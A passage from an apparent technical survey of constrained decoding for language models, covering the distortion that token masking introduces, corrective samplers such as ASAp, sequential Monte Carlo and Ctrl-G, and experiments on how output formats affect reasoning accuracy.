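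The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence of the masked distribution from the exact one is the average logarithm of the ratio just described, so it is at most log Γ. It follows that the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, is at most the square root of ½ log Γ.

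In the a/b example, Γ is 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.47 and its bound is 2.30. The total variation distance is 0.34, but its bound of 1.07 is no help because the distance can never exceed 1. The bounds are more useful when the model already mostly follows the format. If every allowed token leads to a legal output at least 95 percent of the time, Γ is at most 1.05 and no probability at that step can shift by more than 0.16. A clear prompt should therefore reduce the distortion, although small distortions can add up over a long output.

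Neither the example nor the bounds show how much masking distorts the output of real systems, since that depends on the model, the prompt and the rule. They also don't show that exact conditioning is more accurate, because it preserves the relative probabilities the model assigns to legal outputs, even when the model assigns a wrong one the highest probability.

### Distance from the original model

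Some papers measure a different gap, the one between masked output and the original model. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) contains a short proof about it. Let p be the model's distribution at one step, q the masked distribution and r any distribution that uses only allowed tokens. Then

KL(r, p) = KL(r, q) − log Z_t

where KL(r, p) is the divergence of r from p. The first term on the right is zero when r equals q and positive otherwise. Masking is therefore the smallest change that makes a single step legal, and its cost is −log Z_t. Over a whole output the costs add up to what Reddy and colleagues call the "projection tax".

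This tax can be zero at the step where masking departs from exact conditioning. In the a/b example, Z_1 is 1, so the tax is zero at the first step, yet all the distortion arises there. At the second step, the tax is 2.30 after `a` and 4.61 after `b`, but only one token is legal, so exact conditioning would force the same choice. The average tax is 3.22. Exact conditioning lies 2.75 (−log 0.064) away from the original model, which is the minimum for any method that writes only legal outputs. The remaining 0.47 is avoidable, so making the smallest possible change at each step doesn't minimize the overall change.

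Reddy and colleagues argue that a large tax also does damage by making the model predict its answer after a prefix it considered unlikely. A model that would naturally begin "The answer is" must instead write a brace, a quotation mark and a field name. They asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only a JSON object with the answer. It gave a probability of 0.46 to 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, and wrote that instead of the correct 14. Exact conditioning would not fix this, because every legal output begins with the same forced characters. The cause of the error is uncertain, though, because the format also gave the model no room for working.

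### The cost of computing the weight

Exact conditioning is hard to do step by step because h sums probabilities over every possible continuation. Pachet and Roy (2026) prove in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that computing such sums exactly is #P-hard in general. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, and no one knows an efficient way to do that.

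The proof builds an artificial model that writes m random bits and treats them as true-or-false values for the m variables of a logical formula. If the values make the formula true, the model writes the end token. Otherwise it writes one more symbol first. The constraint requires the output to be exactly m bits followed by the end token. For the formula "x or y", three of the four assignments make it true, so the total probability of legal output is 3/4. In general, this probability is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^m, so a method for computing it could be used to count the solutions of any such formula.

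Computing h can be hard even when the rule is simple. The rule in this proof only fixes the output's length, which a finite automaton can check. The difficulty comes from the model, whose next prediction can depend on everything it has written. If the model's memory had a limited number of states, as in a simple Markov chain, the decoder could combine those states with the automaton's and compute h efficiently.

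The theorem concerns the worst case over all models of this kind. It doesn't rule out good estimates of h, which several sampling methods use, or repeated attempts without a mask. Repeated attempts are exact but can be slow. They would take about 16 tries on average in the a/b example and could take millions for a rule that the model rarely follows.

### Why masking can't make a legal right answer less likely

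Nguyen and colleagues compare masking with the unmasked model instead of with exact conditioning. They fix the prompt and the reasoning that the model has already written, and apply the mask only to the final answer. Suppose the rule allows the correct answer y*. The formula for whole outputs then gives

masked probability of y* = P(y*) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)

with each Z_t measured along the path of y*. Every allowed mass is at most 1, so their product is too, and dividing by it can't reduce the probability. The probability rises if the mask removes even one token that the model might have written somewhere along that path.

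The a/b table agrees with this result. If "a" is the right answer, masking raises its probability from 0.06 to 0.60. If "ba" is right, its probability rises from 0.004 to 0.40. But the proof does not depend on y* being correct, so it applies to wrong legal outputs too. If "a" is right, masking makes it 10 times as likely, but it makes the wrong answer "ba" 100 times as likely.

Whether that counts as harm depends on what happens to illegal outputs. If they count as wrong answers, as in the theorem, masking raises accuracy from 6 to 60 percent. A developer who could detect illegal outputs and retry would get exact conditioning and 93.75 percent accuracy. Masking also raises the share of well-formed wrong answers from 0.4 to 40 percent of all outputs, and software will accept these without an error message. The same change would appear as a drop from 93.75 to 60 percent in a study that scored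 only parseable outputs, but as a tenfold gain in one that scored all outputs. If "ba" were the right answer, the distortion would help, because masking would give it a probability of 0.40, compared with 0.0625 under exact conditioning.

The theorem is about sampling, but a similar guarantee holds for greedy decoding. If the unmasked decoder produces a correct answer that the constraint allows, each token in that answer was the most probable at its step. Each token is still the most probable after masking, so the masked decoder produces the same answer.

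Beam search can break the guarantee if it ranks texts by their masked probabilities. In a modified version of the example, the first token is `a` with probability 0.45 and `b` with probability 0.55. The model stops after `a` with probability 0.9, and after `b` it produces `a` with probability 0.5. Unmasked beam search with a width of two ranks "a" (0.405) above "ba" (0.275). Masking raises these probabilities to 0.45 and 0.55, so the search ranks "ba" first.

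### What the no-harm theorem assumes

The theorem applies only if the reasoning is the same with and without the mask. Many systems ask the model to reason inside a JSON field, so the mask is active while the model works out its answer and may change its reasoning. The prompt must also stay the same, because adding a description of the format changes the model's probabilities before any mask applies.

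The mask must also allow the right answer in the form the model would give it. In the cafeteria example, a mask that required a bare number raised the probability of 9 from 0.16 to 0.40, as the theorem predicts. But suppose that, without the mask, 80 percent of the outputs beginning with "The", which have a probability of 0.50, would be worked solutions ending in 9. If these are also marked correct, accuracy without the mask is 0.16 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.56, and the mask lowers it to 0.40.

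Nguyen and colleagues avoid this result by counting a correct answer in the wrong format as an error. They acknowledge that a developer who accepts JSON in Markdown code markers must write a schema that allows the markers. Otherwise, the mask removes right answers and the theorem's assumption fails. An incomplete mask can break the assumption in the same way.

### When the rule applies to the reasoning

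Nguyen and colleagues divide constraints on the reasoning itself into three cases, according to which pairs of reasoning trace and final answer the constraint allows.

- **Total exclusion.** The rule allows no correct pair, so accuracy is zero. The careless cap of 5 on the cafeteria answer would do this.
- **Oracle constraint.** The rule allows only correct pairs, so accuracy is 100 percent. A rule that permitted only "23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9" would qualify, but its designer would have to know the solution already.
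- **Partial retention.** The rule excludes some correct pairs and leaves some incorrect ones. This is the usual case in practice, and accuracy can rise or fall.

A calculation with invented figures shows why the practical case is indeterminate. Suppose a model reaches the right answer 60 percent of the time, and a rule excludes half of the probability of correct pairs, leaving 0.30. If the rule also excludes a quarter of the probability of incorrect pairs, 0.30 remains there too, and exact conditioning gives an accuracy of 50 percent. If it excludes three quarters of the incorrect probability, only 0.10 remains, and accuracy rises to 75 percent. Under exact conditioning, a rule helps if it removes a larger share of the incorrect pairs than of the correct ones, but a designer usually can't measure these shares in advance. Masking adds further uncertainty because it boosts some of the remaining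 pairs more than others.

The three cases leave out a rule that keeps every correct pair and removes only some incorrect ones. Such a rule can't lower accuracy, because dividing by the allowed masses never reduces the probability of a permitted trace, just as it never reduces that of a permitted answer. Few rules on reasoning meet this condition. A program that blocked false equations would come close, but it would also block traces that reach the right answer through errors that cancel out.

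### Short outputs and fixed-depth models

A rule can also leave no room for reasoning. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a rule limits which problems a model can solve, however well it is trained. The proof treats the model as a Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates through which bits flow in one direction. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates from input to output, so it measures how many operations must happen one after another.

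The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve for inputs of every length. The number of gates may grow with the input, but no faster than a fixed power of its length. Besides the usual logic gates, the circuits may use threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a set number of their inputs are 1. Deciding which of two candidates won an election is in TC0, because one threshold gate can check whether a candidate received more than half the votes. A further condition, uniformity, requires that a simple procedure can generate the circuit for each input length.

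The proof starts from a 2023 result by Merrill and Sabharwal about transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes the whole input in parallel. If the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length, a TC0 circuit can reproduce the computation behind one token. Banerjee and colleagues then add the constraint:

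1. If the grammar accepts only finitely many strings, the longest has some fixed number of tokens, N, whatever the input.
2. Each token requires a circuit of fixed depth C. The mask adds only a multiplication by zeros and ones.
3. Stacking the circuits for all N tokens gives a depth of about N × C, which is still fixed.

The model's whole output therefore comes from a circuit in TC0, and the model can't solve any problem outside that class.

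The example is reachability in a directed graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows. The question is whether a path leads from point s to point t, and the grammar allows only the answers 0 and 1. This problem is among the hardest in NL, the class of problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it may guess. If TC0 and NL are different classes, as complexity theorists widely believe, no model of this kind can answer correctly for every graph.

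A model that can write intermediate steps can follow the arrows one at a time. It writes that s leads to u, then that u leads to v, and continues until it reaches t or runs out of new points. The number of tokens grows with the size of the graph, so the total computation isn't limited to a fixed depth.

Banerjee and colleagues turn this idea into a new grammar of the form

G_a → R G

where G is the original answer grammar and R allows a reasoning section of any length. They show that for any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, there is a fixed-depth transformer that can carry out its computation under such a grammar. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. The token records the machine's state, the symbols it reads and writes, and how it moves along its memory tapes. There are only finitely many such records, so R can simply allow any sequence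 of them. The transformer's output already fits the grammar, so the mask changes nothing, and the final answer still belongs to G.

In practice, R would be ordinary text. A rule for the cafeteria problem could allow any explanation, followed by a marker and a whole number. CRANE, the decoding method that Banerjee and colleagues built on this idea, applies the grammar only between such markers.

The expressivity theorem and the no-harm theorem are consistent. Nguyen and colleagues compare answers that follow the same reasoning, while Banerjee and colleagues compare a model that can write out its reasoning with one that can't. The loss in the second comparison comes from the short output, and the mask matters only because it enforces that length. An unconstrained model that answered "yes" or "no" immediately would face the same limit, but a model that reasoned first and then answered under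 a mask would not.

The theorem is of little use for predicting how accurate a particular model will be on problems of ordinary size, because it concerns inputs that grow without limit. A transformer with dozens of layers may be able to solve a small graph problem or a three-step arithmetic problem in a single token. The positive result shows only that a suitable transformer exists. Training may not produce one, and an existing model may not use the extra space well.

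Whether a grammar is finite or infinite is also a poor guide to how much room it leaves for reasoning. A cap of 10,000 tokens makes any set of outputs finite, so the theorem formally applies even though the model has plenty of room to reason. The proof doesn't cover the rule `[0-9]+`, which accepts infinitely many strings but leaves no room for explanation because it allows only digits. Banerjee and colleagues list infinite grammars as an open question.

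## Sampling methods that reweight tokens instead of only removing them

Exact conditioning weights each token by h, the chance that the unmasked model would complete the output legally after that token. Because h is usually too hard to compute, researchers have built samplers that estimate it or that correct masked samples afterwards.

In the a/b example, the model starts with `a` (probability 0.6, h = 0.1) or `b` (probability 0.4, h = 0.01). The legal output "ba" should make up 6.25 percent of outputs, but a mask raises its share to 40 percent.

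### ASAp: learning from dead ends

In the 2024 paper that derived the exact weight, Park and colleagues also proposed a way to approximate it. Their algorithm, ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures), starts out as ordinary masking and adjusts itself after every output:

1. Set the estimate of h to 1 for every legal prefix.
2. Draw a complete output, multiplying each token's probability by the estimate for the prefix it creates.
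3. Work back through that output from the end. At each prefix, add up the probabilities of the possible next tokens, each multiplied by its own estimate, and store the sum as the new estimate. Illegal tokens contribute zero.
4. Draw the next output with the new estimates.

Park and colleagues prove that the estimates never fall below h and that they converge to it as the number of samples grows.

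Suppose the first output is "a". The model gave the end token a probability of 0.1 after `a`, so the estimate for that prefix drops from 1 to 0.1. The estimate for `b` is still 1 because no sample has started with `b`. The weights for the next first token are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for `a` and 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 for `b`, which gives "ba" a probability of 0.40 / 0.46 = 0.87. The first correction therefore moves the distribution further from the target. The next output will probably be "ba", which lowers the estimate for `b` to 0.01. The weights are then 0.06 for `a` and 0.004 for `b`, and the distribution matches the target exactly.

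Two different outputs are enough in this example, but a real grammar has far more prefixes than a sampler can visit, so the correction can stay uneven for a long time. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked a model to write test scripts for the database engine SQLite. With 100 samples, ASAp was further from exact conditioning than plain masking was.

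Park and colleagues tested ASAp with Mistral-7B, drawing 2,000 samples per problem. Some problems required a short program that edits strings, such as one that turns "Nancy FreeHafer" into "N.F.". Others required a formula on four-bit numbers that meets a logical condition, or the grammatical structure of a sentence. They measured how close each method came to the target distribution by comparing the average probability of its outputs with the average under that distribution, then summing the squared differences. The table also gives the total number of correct samples for the 16 string problems and eight bit-vector problems with published counts.

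| Task | Squared gap, mask | Squared gap, ASAp | Correct samples, mask | Correct samples, ASAp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String programs | 2.259 | 1.242 | 13,221 of 32,000 | 9,400 of 32,000 |
| Bit-vector formulas | 1.852 | 0.802 | 3,565 of 16,000 | 4,368 of 16,000 |
| Sentence structure | 0.109 | 0.159 | not reported | not reported |

On the string problems, ASAp nearly halved the gap but produced fewer correct programs than masking. Each method far outperformed the other on some problems. On one about combining names, ASAp was right 1,588 times and masking 12 times, while on one about extracting last names, ASAp was right 285 times and masking 1,526 times. ASAp's totals include samples drawn before its estimates had settled, so they don't show how accurate exact conditioning would be.

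### Sequential Monte Carlo: several partial outputs at once

Sequential Monte Carlo avoids estimating h for each prefix. It writes several outputs side by side, called particles, and gives each one a weight. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, repeat three steps until every particle is complete:

1. Extend each particle by one token, using an ordinary mask.
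2. Multiply its weight by the allowed mass Z_t at that step.
3. If the weights have become very uneven, draw a new set of particles in proportion to them. Heavy particles then appear several times and light ones tend to disappear.

Masking divides an output's probability by the allowed mass Z_t at every step, and the weight reverses this by multiplying by each Z_t. The decoder already computes Z_t to apply the mask, so this correction adds almost no computation.

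In the a/b example, suppose that six of ten particles start with `a` and four with `b`. The allowed mass at the first step is 1, so all the weights stay at 1. At the second step it is 0.1 for the `a` particles and 0.01 for the `b` particles. The `a` particles then have a total weight of 0.6 and the `b` particles 0.04, so "ba" holds 0.04 / 0.64 = 6.25 percent of the weight, which is the correct share. With a less typical draw of five and five, it would hold 9.1 percent. Using more particles makes such errors smaller.

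The weights can also include the results of checks that are too slow to run on every token in the vocabulary, because the system runs these checks only on the particles. Loula and colleagues ran unfinished Python code to look for errors, simulated a plan to see whether it reached the stated goal, and checked that each database column belonged to a table in the query. These checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, though running ten particles also takes more computation than generating one output.

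The table shows average scores with ten particles. For molecules, the score measures how drug-like the molecule is, from 0 to 1, and for the other tasks it is the share of correct answers. The Python task used no grammar because the model already wrote grammatical code reliably.

| Task | Model | No constraint | Mask | Mask and weights | With extra checks and resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
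| Block-stacking goals | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.083 | 0.419 |
| Molecules | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.228 | 0.577 |
| Python for data science | Llama 3 70B | 0.213 | – | – | 0.407 |
| Database queries | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.597 | 0.620 |

Comparing "mask" with "mask and weights" isolates the benefit of sampling closer to exact conditioning. Adding the weights raised results by about 4 points on database queries and the molecule score by 0.04, but brought no gain on block-stacking goals. The last column shows much larger gains for the first two tasks in the table, largely because the extra checks supply information that the grammar lacks. In the Python task, for instance, the check ran the code on a test case, and test cases also decided the final score.

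Loula and colleagues measured how close each method's samples came to the target distribution, which here included the extra checks, by running every method 100 times on one typical problem from each of the four tasks. On all four, samples without the weight correction were significantly further from the target. Resampling during generation also saved computation, because on three of the tasks it needed only a tenth as many particles to do at least as well as weighting only the finished outputs.

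### Rejection, resampling and Markov chains

Sampling without a mask until an output is legal is exact but can be very slow. For the SQLite scripts, only 2 of 500 unmasked outputs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were legal.

A sampler can speed this up by recording the illegal branches it finds. In the a/b example, 6.4 percent of unmasked outputs are legal. After one failure that begins "aa", the sampler can rule out that whole branch, which holds 54 percent of the probability. The next try's chance of success rises to 0.064 / 0.46, or about 14 percent. Once a failure that begins "bb" rules out that branch too, every try succeeds. Ruling out illegal branches doesn't change the proportions of the legal outputs, so the samples stay exact. According to Özgü and colleagues, Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling keeps such a record, while Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling rejects candidates early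 to cut off illegal paths.

Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, start from an unmasked output and revise it to satisfy the constraint. For each position, they compute how probable each alternative word would be if the rest of the text stayed the same. They then treat the positions as independent, which makes it feasible to draw a valid text close to the original. To correct for this approximation, the method draws several such texts, weights each by its probability under the full model relative to its chance of being drawn, and picks one according to the weights.

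With this method, Llama3-8B solved every puzzle in a test set of Sudokus with ten empty cells, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini solved fewer than half without constraints. But the constraint contained the rules of Sudoku, so any completed grid it allowed was correct. The test didn't compare the method with an ordinary mask, so it doesn't show what the weighting added.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use a Markov chain, which revises one legal output again and again:

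1. Write a first output under a mask.
2. Choose a random point in it, keep the text before that point, and write a new ending under the mask.
3. Compute r = [P(new) × q(old | new)] / [P(old) × q(new | old)], where P is the original model's probability and q(new | old) is the chance of proposing the new output from the old one.
4. Accept the new output with probability r, or always if r is above 1. Otherwise keep the old one.
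5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and return the last output.

In the simplest version, each step rewrites the whole output. For a move from "ba" to "a" in the a/b example, r is then (0.06 × 0.4) / (0.004 × 0.6) = 10, so the chain always accepts the move, but it accepts the reverse move only one time in ten. The probability of "ba" falls from 40 percent to 18.4 percent after one step, 10.6 percent after two and 7.8 percent after three, and it approaches 6.25 percent with further steps.

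Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that no step moves the distribution further from the target in any chain that sometimes rewrites the whole output. ASAp has no such guarantee. However, a chain of ten steps needs up to ten further generations for one final output. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chains came closer to exact conditioning than masking or ASAp. The researchers also used the chains' outputs as starting inputs for automated software testing of SQLite and of libxml2, a library for reading XML files. These inputs exercised more of each program's code than inputs from the other two methods. This practical benefit depends more on variety among the outputs than on the correctness of any one of them.

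### Ctrl-G: looking ahead with a simpler model

A hidden Markov model has the limited memory that makes h feasible to compute. At each position it is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, and the current state alone determines the probabilities of the token it produces and of the state that follows. Zhang, Kung and colleagues, in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, use such a model to estimate h. Their system, Ctrl-G, works as follows:

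1. Draw a large number of texts from the language model and train a hidden Markov model to imitate them.
2. Write the rule as a finite automaton.
3. Start at the last position and work backwards. For every pair of hidden state and automaton state, compute the probability of ending in an accepting state.
4. During generation, multiply the language model's probability for each token by the hidden Markov model's estimate of eventual success.

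The first step takes a lot of computation, but a developer needs to do it only once per language model. For the 7-billion-parameter model TULU2, it used 5 million sample texts and a hidden Markov model with 32,768 states and about 2 billion parameters. The extra time per token grows with the size of the automaton but not with the length of the text.

Only the relative sizes of the estimates matter. If the simpler model put h at 0.2 after `a` and 0.02 after `b`, both estimates would be twice the true value, but "ba" would still get exactly 6.25 percent. If the estimates were 0.1 and 0.05, "ba" would get 25 percent. Poor estimates don't weaken the guarantee, because the estimate is zero for any token that rules out a legal ending.

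Zhang and colleagues also tried Ctrl-G on 293 of the 1,319 grade-school math problems in the GSM8K test set, those where TULU2 had failed to use all the numbers in the question. They required every number to appear somewhere in the written reasoning (23, 20 and 6 in the cafeteria problem), drew 16 solutions per problem and took the most common answer. Accuracy was 28.3 percent, 3.4 points higher than without the rule, or about ten more problems solved. The gain is small, and the problems were chosen because the model had made a particular mistake on them. The rule checks only that each number appears, so a solution that adds the 20 apples instead of subtracting them would pass.

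### A correction from the parser's state

The decoder's parser already tracks which parts of the grammar are still open, and this may help predict whether the model will finish with a legal output. In 2026, Özgü and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, used this information to build SHIM. They drew 1,000 unmasked outputs per grammar and ran the parser over them. At every step they recorded the parser state, the lexer state and the next token, as well as whether the complete output was legal. They then trained a small statistical model to predict legality from those three features. During generation, the decoder adds the logarithm of this prediction to the masked logits.

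In the a/b example, about 600 of the 1,000 training outputs would start with `a`, 60 of them legal, and about 400 with `b`, only 4 of them legal. SHIM could learn the right correction from those counts, but with so few legal `b` outputs, the correction is sensitive to chance. "ba" would end up with a probability of 3.2 percent if only 2 of the `b` outputs were legal, and 9.1 percent if 6 were.

Özgü and colleagues tested three versions with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for bit-vector problems. Two versions, a small neural network and a logistic regression, used all three features. The third was a logistic regression that used only the next token. They stopped ASAp at 100 samples because running it to convergence would have taken too long. The table gives averages over the 14 grammars, with closeness measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

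| Method | Divergence from exact conditioning | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Mask only | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, next token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

The logistic regression was faster than the mask alone, apparently because it steered the model away from prefixes that would have forced a long ending. The results were less consistent on four database queries. Both full versions of SHIM came closer than masking on three but were further away on the fourth, the only one that joined two tables. This may be because the parser's state leaves out most of the content. Two prefixes in the same state get the same correction for a given next token, even if the model is much more likely to finish one of them legally.

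### Did closer samples give more correct answers?

The evidence on whether closer sampling improves accuracy is mixed. Özgü and colleagues measured only closeness and the Ctrl-G mathematics test measured only accuracy, so neither shows how the two are related. Park and colleagues and Loula and colleagues measured both. In their experiments, closer sampling came with higher accuracy on bit-vector formulas and database queries, no change on block-stacking goals, and lower accuracy on string programs.

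The theory predicts a mixed result, since exact conditioning improves accuracy only where masking had shifted probability towards wrong answers. On the last-name problem, the mask's bias may have favoured the right program. Loula and colleagues also measured how well the corrected weights predicted correctness. The correlation was 0.81 for database queries, where the correction helped, and 0.14 for block-stacking goals, where it didn't. But it was only 0.22 for molecules, where the correction also helped, so the correlation doesn't fully explain why some tasks improved and others didn't.

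Even where closer sampling helped, the gains were small compared with those from extra checks. This fits controlled experiments in which the decoder itself causes little of the accuracy lost to output formats.

### Fluency

Researchers measure fluency mainly with perplexity or human ratings. Perplexity computed with the model that generated the text also partly measures closeness to exact conditioning, because both favour outputs with a high original probability. Computing perplexity with a separate model gives a more independent measure of fluency.

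Ahmed and colleagues banned a list of offensive words from Llama3-8B's output and measured the output's perplexity with the larger Llama3-70B. The ban barely raised perplexity, from 14.45 without a constraint to 14.50 with either an ordinary mask or their resampling method. Resampling reduced toxicity more than the mask did. For prompts that were already toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in several tries was 38.3 percent without a constraint, 32.4 percent with the mask and 28.0 percent with resampling. A mask can block an offensive word only when the model is about to write it, and by then the rest of the sentence may already be hostile.

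Rules that require particular words can do more damage than bans, which leave the model many other ways to continue. Zhang and colleagues give the example of text that must end with "in the park". Nearly any beginning can still lead to that ending, so a mask has almost no effect until the length limit approaches, and then it forces the phrase in. Guidance, a masking tool, ended one text with "an heavily secured.in the park". Ctrl-G raises the probability of suitable words from the start, and it wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

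People also rated story passages from 1 to 5 for coherence and overall quality. Each system had to continue a story or fill a gap in one, sometimes with required phrases and a word limit. The raters didn't know about these rules.

| System and task | Rating, no rules | Rating, phrases and length | Obeyed both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-G, continuation | 4.13 | 3.96 | 100% |
| GPT-4, continuation | 4.48 | 4.26 | 59% |
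| Ctrl-G, filling a gap | 3.77 | 3.59 | 100% |
| GPT-4, filling a gap | 3.79 | 3.10 | 27% |

The rules lowered Ctrl-G's ratings by less than 0.2 points. GPT-4 received its rules only in the prompt. Because raters did not compare Ctrl-G with an ordinary mask, the ratings can't show how much fluency the look-ahead recovered.

### Soft penalties

A soft penalty makes illegal tokens less likely without ruling them out. The simplest kind subtracts a fixed number λ from their logits, which multiplies their probabilities by exp(−λ) before rescaling. In the five-token cafeteria example, the illegal tokens have a total probability of 0.60. With λ = 3 this falls to about 0.03 / 0.43, or 7 percent. As λ grows, the penalty approaches a mask.

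With a soft penalty, the decoder cannot guarantee a legal output, and the risk of an illegal one grows with length. If each token has a 1 percent chance of being illegal, an output of 100 tokens is legal only about 37 percent of the time.

In return, the model can still produce a correct answer when the rule is wrong. If a developer mistakenly capped the cafeteria answer at 5, a mask would make the right answer, 9, impossible, while a soft penalty would only make it less likely. Soft penalties are useful when the rule comes from an incomplete source, such as a knowledge graph with missing facts.

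Some systems replace the fixed penalty with a trained classifier that estimates how likely each token is to lead to a legal output. This resembles Ctrl-G's look-ahead, but the classifier can give impossible continuations a score above zero. Zhang and colleagues compared published results for two such systems, FUDGE and NADO, on a task that asks for a sentence containing three to five given words. FUDGE included all the words in 47.0 percent of its sentences on the test set, and NADO did so in 88.8 percent on a separate development set. Ctrl-G reached 100 percent on both sets.

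Developers can also combine hard and soft rules. In Loula and colleagues' system, a check can return any non-negative number. A zero removes a particle, and 0.5 halves its weight. A grammar can therefore rule out invalid outputs while a quality score only makes outputs more or less likely.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in several at a time, in any order, so a left-to-right mask doesn't work. Masking each position separately isn't enough either. If "1." and ".1" are both legal numbers, a full stop is legal in either position, but filling both at once could give "..". Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, combine the model's predictions for all positions with an automaton and draw a complete legal sequence at each step. This is exact for a single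 step, though not for the whole generation. On a test of function calls in JSON, it raised Dream-7B's accuracy from 63.9 to 71.5 percent, and in a timing test on similar tasks it added about 4 percent to the running time. On mathematics problems, where the rule covered only the notation of formulas, accuracy barely moved, from 39.9 to 40.2 percent for Dream-7B and from 49.6 to 49.2 percent for LLaDA-8B. For context-free grammars, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead-Then-Verify*, fill the remaining gaps before the last written token in up to ten sampled ways, and accept a new token if the parser finds that at least one of the resulting texts could still become legal. This raised the share of Dream-7B's C++ programs with correct syntax from 76.2 to 96.0 percent, but the share that passed their tests rose only from 25.6 to 33.5 percent.

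## Controlled experiments on output formats and reasoning accuracy

Early experiments on output formats often changed the prompt and the decoder together, so they couldn't show which affected accuracy. More recent experiments either turn the token mask on and off with the same prompt or vary the format with the same decoder.

### An early warning and a rebuttal

The worry that output formats harm reasoning spread largely because of one paper, *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024). *Let Me Speak Freely?* tested five models on three reasoning tasks: GSM8K, Last Letter and Shuffled Objects. In Last Letter, the model is given four names and must join their last letters in order, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" becomes "nrdn". In Shuffled Objects, the model reads about a series of swaps and must work out who ends up with what. Every reply had to contain some reasoning and a final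 answer.

In one condition, the prompt asked for plain text. In another, it described a layout in a common data format (JSON, XML or YAML). With three of the models, the researchers also used JSON mode, a setting meant to produce valid JSON, which they assumed works by masking. They used another model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract the final answers, and averaged the results over nine wordings of the prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent.

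| Model | GSM8K, text | GSM8K, JSON requested | GSM8K, JSON mode | Last Letter, text | Last Letter, JSON requested | Last Letter, JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 23.4 | – | 57.7 | 56.7 | – |
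| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5 | 84.2 | – | 56.8 | 39.0 | – |

Some of the worst scores have specific causes. On Last Letter, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model generated its answer before its reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku lost 63 points on GSM8K, but about 60 percent of its JSON replies there failed to parse. Its accuracy was 87.0 percent when the prompt asked for JSON without prescribing fields. Parsing failures don't explain every drop, since Llama 3 8B lost 42 points on Last Letter even though almost all its JSON was readable.

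Structured formats often improved accuracy on classification tasks. When Gemini 1.5 Flash had to pick a diagnosis from 49 diseases, its accuracy was 41.6 percent in plain text, 60.3 percent when the prompt asked for JSON, and 84.9 percent in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode narrowed the possible answers, which would make it partly a validity constraint. The large losses on reasoning tasks disappeared when they used OpenAI's newer schema-enforcing service with GPT-4o mini. Accuracy on GSM8K was 94.6 percent in plain text and 91.7 percent with the service, while accuracy on Last Letter was 83.1 percent in plain text and 86.1 percent with the service.

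In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied for dottxt, a company that works on structured generation and so has a stake in the answer. He found that the only format instruction in the JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 8B was that the model "must use the tool". The prompt didn't mention JSON, the required fields or what the tool was, while the plain-text prompt specified the layout of the answer.

Kurt also showed how much the score depends on the program that extracts the answers. On one set of recorded plain-text replies from Llama 3 8B, a strict pattern found the right answer 35 percent of the time, the extraction model 57 percent and a more flexible pattern 61 percent. The strict pattern missed replies such as "AAA R" for "AAAR".

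He then ran Llama 3 8B on Last Letter again with a better prompt and an example that matched the task. With the JSON prompt, accuracy was 73 percent without a mask and 77 percent with one. With the plain-text prompt, it was 66 percent without a mask, using the flexible pattern, and 68 percent with one. On 150 questions, these gains amount to about six and three more correct answers.

The rerun undermines the claim that masking caused the collapse, but it is weaker evidence that masking improves reasoning. Kurt's rule required an answer of exactly four letters, which constrains validity as well as format because it rules out wrong answers of any other length.

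### Separating the prompt from the mask

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the two effects separately in *The Format Tax*. They tested six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and four closed models, available only through their providers. The reasoning tasks were 500 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, 198 science questions from GPQA, and 500 ZebraLogic puzzles, which require matching people with attributes from a list of clues. A fourth task was open-ended writing. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents.

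For each combination, the researchers compared three conditions:

- **Freeform.** The prompt contains only the task.
- **Format requested.** The prompt also describes the format, with a grammar, examples or both, but there is no mask.
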